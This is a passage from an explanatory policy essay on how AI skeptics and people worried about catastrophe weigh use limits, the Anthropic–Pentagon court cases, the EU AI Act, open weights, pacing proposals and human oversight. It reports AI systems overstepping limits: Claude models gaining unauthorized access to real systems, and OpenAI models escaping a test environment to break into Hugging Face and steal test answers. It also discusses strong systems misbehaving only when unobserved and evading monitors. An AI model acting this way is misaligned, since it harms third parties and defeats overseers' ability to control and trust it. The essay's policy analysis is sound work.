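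The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other law on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinions in detail. The majority read this law as covering any risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the department needs, whatever the person's motive. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage and deception. She warned that any company replacing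 Anthropic would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label.

Both sides argued from reliability. Anthropic said Claude was too unreliable to fire weapons on its own, while the government said a restricted Claude was too unreliable to take into battle. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A use limit that a company builds into its model can look like a malfunction to the customer, much as the hospital's auditor might count a safety refusal as a failed request. Here, though, the government had less reason to fear a sudden shutdown, because the limits were only contractual.

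Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The government's appeal in the California case was pending in October. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those contractors supply, but the broader bans are not in force.

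Neither court had to decide whether AI should control weapons. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the department free to buy another company's model without the limits. A limit on every supplier would have to come from Congress or the department's own rules.

### What happens when the system improves

In his statement, Amodei gave nearly opposite reasons for the two limits. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI was "simply not reliable enough", but he wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and Anthropic offered to help make the AI more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance partly because AI was becoming so capable. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. As AI improves, the main argument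 against autonomous weapons therefore weakens, while the argument against mass surveillance gets stronger.

Amodei also had reasons to worry about autonomous weapons that work. In a January essay that Lin's order describes, he discussed them alongside surveillance and called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The February statement added that autonomous weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, which don't yet exist. But reliability was the more prominent argument, perhaps because a military customer is likely to care about it. The drawback of relying on it is that the customer can return in a year with better test results and ask Anthropic to drop the limit.

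Following a single use of AI through several improvements makes the conflict clearer. Suppose an army wants armed drones to choose and attack enemy vehicles without a person's approval. Its human crews hit a civilian vehicle by mistake in 1 of every 200 attacks. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the drones can do | Attack alone, with a mistake in 1 of 20 attacks | Attack in small groups, with a mistake in 1 of 200 | Plan and fight a campaign in their thousands, with a mistake in 1 of 10,000 |
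| Limit based on unreliability | A person must approve every attack | No approval needed in conditions where tests show that the drones match human crews | No approval needed in most conditions |
| Limit based on dangerous capability | Ordinary weapons security, perhaps with an early ban as a precaution | A cap on the size of each group, and a separate way to shut it down | No autonomous attacks unless the army can show that nobody could misuse the whole force and that it can't escape control |

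At level 1, both groups can support a ban, although the drones aren't yet capable enough to be a catastrophic danger. Someone worried about catastrophe might want the ban mainly because it would be easier to pass before the army depended on the drones. At level 2, both groups might accept some autonomous attacks, but under different conditions.

At level 3, the two groups disagree about the ban itself. In 1,000 attacks, human crews would make about five mistakes, while the drones would probably make none. A skeptic who objected only to mistakes would have to admit that keeping the ban means more civilian deaths. But the error rate in ordinary attacks doesn't measure two other dangers. One person could use a force of these drones to carry out a coup without persuading any soldiers to join. And if the drones all ran the same faulty model, they might all turn on the wrong targets at once.

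A ban on autonomous attacks "until the technology is reliable" would therefore lapse just when people worried about catastrophe wanted it most. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the army to show both that the drones perform at least as well as human crews where it plans to use them and that no single person or fault could turn the force against the public. A skeptic could reasonably complain that the second requirement might block a life-saving improvement to guard against a coup that never happens. But legislators would have settled that disagreement before the drones reached level 3.

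Limits based on danger don't have to keep tightening. If researchers found a reliable way to verify an AI system's goals, someone worried about loss of control could accept more autonomy. But the person in command of the system could still use it to stage a coup.

### When evidence lifts an objection

Breast cancer screening shows how a trial can answer the objection that AI is unreliable. In a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, published by Gommers and colleagues in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent.

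Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. A better sign of benefit is a fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings, since screening missed some of those. In the trial, cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

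After the Swedish trial, a health service that required two radiologists because it doubted the software would have good reason to change its rule. There was never similar reason to trust the sepsis tool. The trial does not justify removing radiologists altogether, since they were involved throughout.

People worried about catastrophe have little reason to object to mammography software, because it can do hardly anything except read mammograms. Limits on the use of narrow tools like this can be based on evidence of how well they work. If a hospital gave the same job to a general-purpose model connected to its network, a trial of how well the model read mammograms would not show what else it might do.

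### The EU's list of uses

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for high-risk uses, and imposes transparency duties for systems that pose limited risks (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). The original bans were already in force when the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

| Category | What it covers | Start date |
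|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Harmful manipulation; exploiting people's vulnerabilities; social scoring; predicting crimes from profiling alone; building face databases by mass scraping; reading emotions at work or school, with some exceptions; inferring traits such as religion from biometric data; most live face recognition by police in public | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
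| High-risk AI in regulated products | Safety functions in products such as toys and elevators | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

Most of the bans protect people's rights, so neither skepticism about AI's capabilities nor concern about catastrophe fully explains them. Social scoring, for example, can be oppressive even if the scores are accurate. The rules for high-risk systems do more to address skeptics' concerns. They require suppliers to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, and build systems that are accurate, robust, secure against attack and designed for human oversight. An AI system may control safety functions in a power grid if its supplier meets these requirements.

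The Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. It therefore does not restrict autonomous weapons, where the two worries most clearly lead to the same policy, and it would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's. For the uses the Act does cover, the European Commission can add items to the high-risk list or remove them as new dangers appear or the evidence improves.

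### Are lists of uses the right approach?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to regulating a whole sector the same way. A hospital might use AI to write appointment reminders or to decide who gets a kidney. A strict rule for all of health care would needlessly hamper the reminders, while a lenient one would be too weak for the kidney decisions. They also take seriously the concern that rules for high-risk AI are already so burdensome that they could produce "runaway bureaucracy".

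They do want regulation where AI can have serious consequences. One of their examples is the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. These rules don't restrict most automated trading, and they work the same way whether the cause is a programming error or deliberate manipulation, so they address both worries.

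The AI Act partly answers the objection about sectors. Within each area it lists specific uses, such as screening job applicants, and it exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. However, suppliers initially decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness.

Regulators could set more precise limits by permitting AI for a particular task in particular conditions, then extending that permission as the evidence improves. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar process for self-driving cars, which developers spent more than two decades testing in increasingly realistic conditions and improving with the resulting data. This approach would suit a skeptic well, but the limits would loosen automatically unless each extension also required a check for new dangers.

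People worried about catastrophe object that a list of uses misses general-purpose models. The same model might write letters, screen job applicants and break into computer networks, and a criminal will ignore any list of permitted uses. The Act deals with this partly by placing separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Governments could go further and restrict the models themselves.

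General-purpose models also make the high-risk rules harder to apply. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model must ensure that the finished tool complies. But as Punzi and colleagues point out, the model's developer may not share the technical information needed to prove it. Skeptics therefore have their own reason to want the law to place duties on model developers.

Lists of uses can also fail to cover what happens inside AI companies. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A rule about which customers may use Claude, and for what, would not prevent a similar incident during a company's own tests.

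Legislators could extend use limits to AI companies' own work. For example, they could forbid companies to let a model approve its successor's release or change the system that monitors it. Both groups could support this for the same reasons they support the rule on critical systems. To enforce such a rule, a regulator would need access to the company's internal records, since no customer could notice a violation.

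## Should powerful models be held back or made widely available?

An AI model that finds hidden flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. Many people concerned about catastrophe therefore favor nonproliferation, which would limit who has such models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more safety from resilience, which often means giving defenders and competitors powerful AI too. Skeptics and people concerned about catastrophe disagree more sharply on this than on any other policy question, but they mostly disagree about long or permanent restrictions. A delay of a few months can make sense to both sides if defenders use the time.

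### Five ways to hold AI back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for nonproliferation, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that names the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be, and smuggled chips could detect their location and shut down. Unlike ideas, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Computing power also matters a great deal to performance. The paper reports a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power behind a model and its benchmark results.

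Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it builds or releases a model. Its purpose is to find dangerous abilities before criminals do. Mandatory testing is milder, but it amounts to licensing if the government can block a model that fails.

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group, such as security teams, and later to everyone else. This gives defenders a head start and lets the developer see how people misuse the model before it is widely available.

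The argument for limiting open-weight models is simpler. Once people download a model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international agreement not to release the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. They would also protect the weights of closed models from terrorists and disloyal employees. They don't think companies can keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services, because trying would take years and drive away many of the companies' researchers.

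Governments or companies can also slow AI development. Licenses, staged release and limits on open weights mostly keep AI away from people who would misuse it. Slower development also gives researchers time to learn how to control a system before anyone builds it, which makes slowing down the most direct response to loss of control inside an AI company.

### Why restrictions could fail or backfire

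The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular level of performance falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that this is the main problem for nonproliferation. A government can watch the few companies at the frontier, but it can't easily watch everyone who could build a model that helps a novice hack a power grid, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add that restrictions become less feasible as developers multiply, and that restrictions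 block good uses along with bad ones.

Restrictions also concentrate the market. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare reliance on a few models to reliance on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a worm that exploited one flaw could infect computers everywhere. If only a few companies can build advanced models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the tendency to leave every safety decision to the developer. For example, a chatbot might read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. They argue that such measures give AI systems more autonomy and access, the same things that would make a superintelligent system dangerous.

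Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence that defenders gain from wide access comes from older security tools. Fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that defenders made better use of these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. They admit that earlier shifts in security were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down leading websites.

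They also cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The case shows that officials can badly misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses. But encryption mainly hides information, so the case is weaker evidence about how to handle a model that might help someone make a virus.

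### What makes an intervention "extraordinary"

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the May essay in reply to Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's risks could justify extraordinary rules against selling dangerous products. They gave three tests for whether an intervention is extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects and nobody has yet demonstrated.
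- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without meeting all three tests, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. A precautionary measure also needs a stronger justification when a less restrictive one could address the same risk.

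Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to every delay. They rank voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention and say that, if done well, it could give defenders more time to prepare. They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". But they worry that if open models catch up within months, a government that wants a longer delay will have to restrict open weights, then online access to closed models, and perhaps eventually research. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

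Toner would hold powerful models back only until defenses are ready. She calls the time between when a frontier model gains an ability and when that ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Short delays and better forecasts of what models will soon do can lengthen the buffer. Governments could use the time to help utilities rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. She doesn't promise that this will work, and if several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves.

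### Harms that outpace repair

Resilience depends on society surviving the first attacks and repairing the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues think society could fail to do this after a biological attack or an attack on critical infrastructure. An engineered virus copies itself, so it could spread around the world before anyone had a treatment. Power grids and water systems often run old software that operators can't easily stop and update. An attack that burned out large transformers could leave a region waiting years for replacements.

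They propose a rule for deciding which technologies to share. Technologies that help defenders more than attackers should spread freely, and governments should limit those that help attackers more and could do catastrophic harm. They consider it debatable whether to limit technologies that help attackers more but do only local harm. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept most of this rule and still disagree about AI, since they expect defenders to have the advantage in cybersecurity.

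In biology, the disagreement is mostly about what happens after a model gives its advice. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to obtain whether or not the attacker used AI. Amodei is less confident. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he worried that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponize a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials. Even a rushed defense would take years, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US covid vaccine program.

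If the materials are easy to get, screening suppliers won't stop the attack, and the case for holding back that ability is strong. If the attack needs rare materials and years of laboratory experience, screening may do more to prevent it than limiting models would. Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions. The tests could show how much a model helps a novice, though probably not how well suppliers would screen the novice's orders.

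### Finding flaws and fixing them

Cybersecurity offers more evidence, because in 2026 AI sped up the discovery of software flaws. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic first gave the model to a select group. Within weeks, Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By then, the hard part was fixing the flaws, which maintainers couldn't do fast enough.

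The Mythos release is moderately good evidence for staged release, since defenders learned about thousands of flaws before the public could use the model. It is stronger evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that society has to invest in defense, because early access to the model didn't provide people to fix those flaws. Large companies can find such people more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts like Anthropic's important but insufficient, because many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They want investment in using AI to test those systems, and rewards for experts who report flaws.

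### Eighteen days without Fable

By June, Anthropic was also selling Fable 5, which had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic, so the company suspended access for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile users would get around the safeguards.

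In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to give federal officials future frontier models to test before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard failure is.

The June order meets all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's tests. Officials acted on a harm they expected, restricted a company and its customers instead of attackers, and used executive power without new legislation. The order also took a defensive tool away from many defenders. It is strong evidence against letting officials decide on releases without published rules, but weaker evidence against licensing under a law with clear standards and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*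 similarly called the order arbitrary but agreed with Anthropic that governments should be able to block unsafe releases.

The rules did not become much clearer that summer. An executive order of June 2 stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, but it also directed the government to build a benchmark for dangerous capabilities. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that licensing would need such a benchmark. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to users vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By early August, the administration had reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models but had not published it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing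 System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June 2 order as continuing the administration's habit of governing by broad executive discretion.

The order also showed the risk of a single point of failure when customers around the world lost Fable at once. Anyone running an open-weight model could have kept using it. But if Fable had been open-weight and had turned out to be dangerous, no order could have recalled it.

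### The open-weights letter

In July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models. Its release set off an industry campaign to defend open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The campaign's main document was Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, as Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development*.

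The letter argues that open models let hospitals, universities and small companies use advanced AI without depending on one supplier. It also says defenders need models comparable to those attackers have, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that others can modify them in ways that are hard to trace. Many of the signatories build on, host or sell equipment for open models, so they had commercial reasons to sign.

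Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign the letter. Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models and called harmless ones a public good. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. He instead proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

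Amodei's position removes the simplest conflict, over whether to ban all open models, because few people on either side want that. But the same test can still affect open and closed models differently. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because its developer can block harmful requests and monitor accounts, while an open model with the same ability might fail because users can strip out its safeguards. Mandatory testing could therefore work as a ban on open release of the most capable models until someone finds safeguards that survive modification, which Amodei thinks new training methods might provide.

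Kimi K3 is strong evidence that a lead in AI is hard to keep. Amodei blames much of the catching up on distillation and smuggled chips, which gives governments a reason to enforce chip controls better. But even if enforcement added several months to the American lead, a policy that depended on a permanent lead would still fail. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objected that Anthropic's argument about China is about which state has powerful AI, and so has more to do with American policy than with safety.

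### Pacing the frontier

The most alarming incident of the summer involved closed models. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they were trying to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI had never intended to release one of the models.

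Limits on who may use a model would not have prevented this, so the incident supports controls on development and internal testing more than it supports nonproliferation. It also gives some support to resilience, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. Sam Altman said the breach had led OpenAI to pause training. He also suggested that AI development might need pacing so that society had time "to harden". A supporter of resilience could make the same argument for slowing down.

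A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to a count quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories made up about 4 percent of the staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10 percent at Anthropic. Several chief scientists signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, found the wording too soft because the signatories promised a better future without saying plainly that AI might kill everyone.

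OpenAI also signed the open-weights letter. The two positions are compatible, because a government could slow frontier research while letting people share models that are a year behind the frontier. Toner makes much the same distinction. She rejects indefinite limits on fixed abilities but sees promise in chip controls that limit how many players can train frontier models.

A pause would be much harder to arrange than a letter. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide what starts and ends the pause. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in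 the world work on technology for verifying such agreements.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary pauses for this reason, adding that militaries want the abilities a pause would restrict. However, legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Companies could do that sooner than governments could write a treaty, but each would still gain by cheating, and an agreement among competitors could raise antitrust problems.

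### Why skeptics disagree about slowing down

A skeptic who thinks today's methods are near their limit sees a pause as needless. A pause would also give up smaller but useful improvements, including in reliability. The skeptic may also see a company's warnings as advertising, because saying that a product could soon outrun human control implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic had recently filed for a public share offering when Amodei signed the pacing letter.

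That suspicion is reasonable, but employees who own valuable shares in a company can still be right about what it is building. The charge of self-interest is also more convincing against a rule that burdens only competitors than against a pause that would bind the company asking for it.

Other skeptics favor slowing down because AI works badly. Axios noted that the campaign for a slowdown was once led by AI skeptics, academics and opponents of local data centers. Someone worried about brittleness might want hospitals and schools to adopt AI more slowly, testing it on their own work first. Slowing adoption is a different policy from slowing research, since a pause in research would leave the sepsis tool in hospitals.

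Slowing the development of new capabilities can speed the adoption of existing AI. Fist and colleagues would pace AI by moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest research to safety, resilience and the spread of existing AI. Zvi likewise expects somewhat slower progress in capabilities to bring more adoption and sales. Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome faster adoption, but a skeptic who thinks people already trust today's systems too much would not, unless the new users also tested what they adopted. One benefit of a pause for such a skeptic is that auditors could finish testing a model before its developer replaced it.

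### When a few months are worth the cost

A delay helps against misuse only if it shortens the time when attackers have a dangerous ability and defenders aren't ready. In a hypothetical example, suppose that everyone will get the ability six months after the first developer, and that defenders start preparing at once. A new rule would delay wide availability by another three months.

| | Flaws in well-funded software | Flaws in old infrastructure | A new biological threat |
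|---|---|---|---|
| Time defenders need | 8 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Exposed time without the rule | 2 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Exposed time with the rule | None | 15 months | 27 months |

Suppose each month of delay costs the public $200 million in lost benefits, so the rule's three-month delay costs $600 million. For old infrastructure, the rule removes three months of exposure, which is worth the cost if the expected damage in each month is above $200 million. Someone who thinks the ability adds a 1 percent monthly chance of a $10 billion attack expects $100 million in damage a month and should reject the delay. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent expects $500 million a month and should accept it.

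For well-funded software, a two-month delay is enough, and the third month costs $200 million without protecting anyone. For the biological threat, the delay removes only a tenth of the exposure, but it is still worth it, because even a 1 in 1,000 monthly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic gives each month of exposure an expected cost of $1 billion. People who expect irreversible harm can therefore support a short delay even when it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

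A skeptic who thinks the model is weak doesn't necessarily favor releasing it widely. A weak model is little use to attackers, but the public also loses little by waiting for it. The strongest objection to holding the model back comes from someone who thinks it is very useful to ordinary people and not much help to attackers.

If defenders start work only when attackers get the model, the infrastructure is exposed for 24 months with or without the rule, and the delay only postpones those months. The effect is similar if defenders need the model to find the flaws and it is held back from them too. A staged release, which gives defenders the model first, is therefore usually better than withholding it from everyone, and a government that orders a delay should pay for repairs during it.

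Loss of control has to be weighed differently, because the developer already has the model that might cause harm. A pause in development is worthwhile if researchers learn enough during it to make the next system safer. Zvi quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless but changed his mind after AI agents greatly sped up the best safety researchers. A six-month pause might now accomplish what a year's pause could not have in the days of GPT-2, an early language model. This would require researchers to keep their access to the best models and use them for safety work.

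A skeptic and someone concerned about catastrophe could therefore agree to a delay that applies to a specified ability, gives defenders access from the first day and ends on a fixed date. They could let the government extend it only if repairs were under way and needed more time. If maintainers had fixed only a few of the reported flaws by the deadline, hiring more people to fix the rest would probably do more good than another three months of delay.

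## Does human oversight answer both worries?

Audits, use limits and delayed releases will miss some faults, so many laws also require a person to watch an AI system while it works. Skeptics and people worried about catastrophe both support this, but they usually have different jobs in mind for that person. A skeptic wants someone to correct a weak system's mistakes, like a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis. Someone worried about loss of control wants a person to restrain a strong system that may act against its instructions, like an engineer who disconnects an agent that has begun copying files it doesn't need. Experiments suggest that people are often bad at correcting a system's mistakes even when they try hard, and those who do it well won't necessarily be good at restraining a strong system.

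### What each job requires

| | Correcting a weak system | Restraining a strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The subject, well enough to recognize a wrong answer | How the system normally behaves, and what it could do with its tools |
| Time | Enough to check each output that matters | Enough to stop an action before it takes effect |
| Information | The evidence in the case, such as the scan and the patient's history | A record of the system's actions that the system can't alter |
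| Authority | To override one answer | To shut down the whole system, even when it seems to be working well |

Both jobs also depend on the person's state of mind. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) borrow four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own behavior (not being exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

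The two jobs differ most in authority. A radiologist can override one reading without affecting the next patient, but an engineer who shuts down a hospital's help desk over one odd file transfer affects the whole hospital. The engineer will hesitate unless managers have promised to accept some false alarms.

A reviewer's record of catching a weak system's mistakes may overstate how well they would catch misbehavior by a strong system with the wrong goals. Unlike the weak system, which makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is looking, the strong one might misbehave only where it expects nobody to check.

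### Green's survey of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policy documents from around the world. These were 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that predict crime or child neglect. Twenty of the 41 restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasized that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

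Green's first finding was that almost no evidence supported these policies. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign off on them. Discretion doesn't reliably help either, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges often rejected a tool's advice to release defendants, so more people stayed in jail. Police in London, by contrast, judged a face recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies that called for "meaningful" oversight defined it precisely. Many suggested explaining the algorithm's reasoning to the overseer, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

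His second finding was that these policies make flawed tools look safe to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have given the same one without the score. But a score is only useful if it sometimes changes a sentence, and in those cases the judge's discretion may not protect the defendant from a bad score. The policies also tend to shift blame from the agency to the reviewer.

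Green proposed that institutions justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Researchers could test laypeople first, since they are easier to recruit, and then the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

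Green's evidence concerns older prediction tools, and it isn't all negative. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Oversight evidently works in some places, so testing it is more worthwhile than assuming it always fails.

The proposal suits skeptics better than people worried about catastrophe. Green would let an algorithm make a decision mostly by itself if the decision needs little human discretion and thorough tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy. That seems right for a narrow tool, but a powerful system might behave well during the tests and badly afterwards. The proposal also covers only government agencies, so an AI company could still hand its own research to a model without anyone's approval.

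### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues as an example. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee MRI cases for a torn ligament, once with an AI's suggestions and once without, with 14 days between rounds. The researchers randomly chose who would have the AI first, and warned the clinicians not to rely completely on it.

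In 132 of the 8,000 readings with AI, a clinician who had answered correctly without AI followed it to a wrong answer. These cases made up 45.5 percent of clinicians' mistakes with AI. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

The 45.5 percent figure makes the AI sound more harmful than it was, because the clinicians made about 1,020 mistakes without it and only 290 with it. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, clinicians gave up the right answer about a quarter of the time, which is a better measure of the bias. The published results also imply that the AI alone was right in about 91 percent of cases, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did separately. The study is evidence of automation bias, but it also provides one of the better arguments for keeping a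 reviewer.

The bias can be much stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82 to 46 percent. Real products may be wrong less often, but the experiment shows that expertise gives only partial protection.

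Language models may make the problem harder because they can give wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions in which the researchers had put serious mistakes. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and those with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. Training was not enough to protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

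*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people overseeing a coding agent. Thirty-six participants each completed six small programming tasks with the agent, which sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made an error that an automatic check caught, and sometimes made an error that passed the check. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that passed it. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

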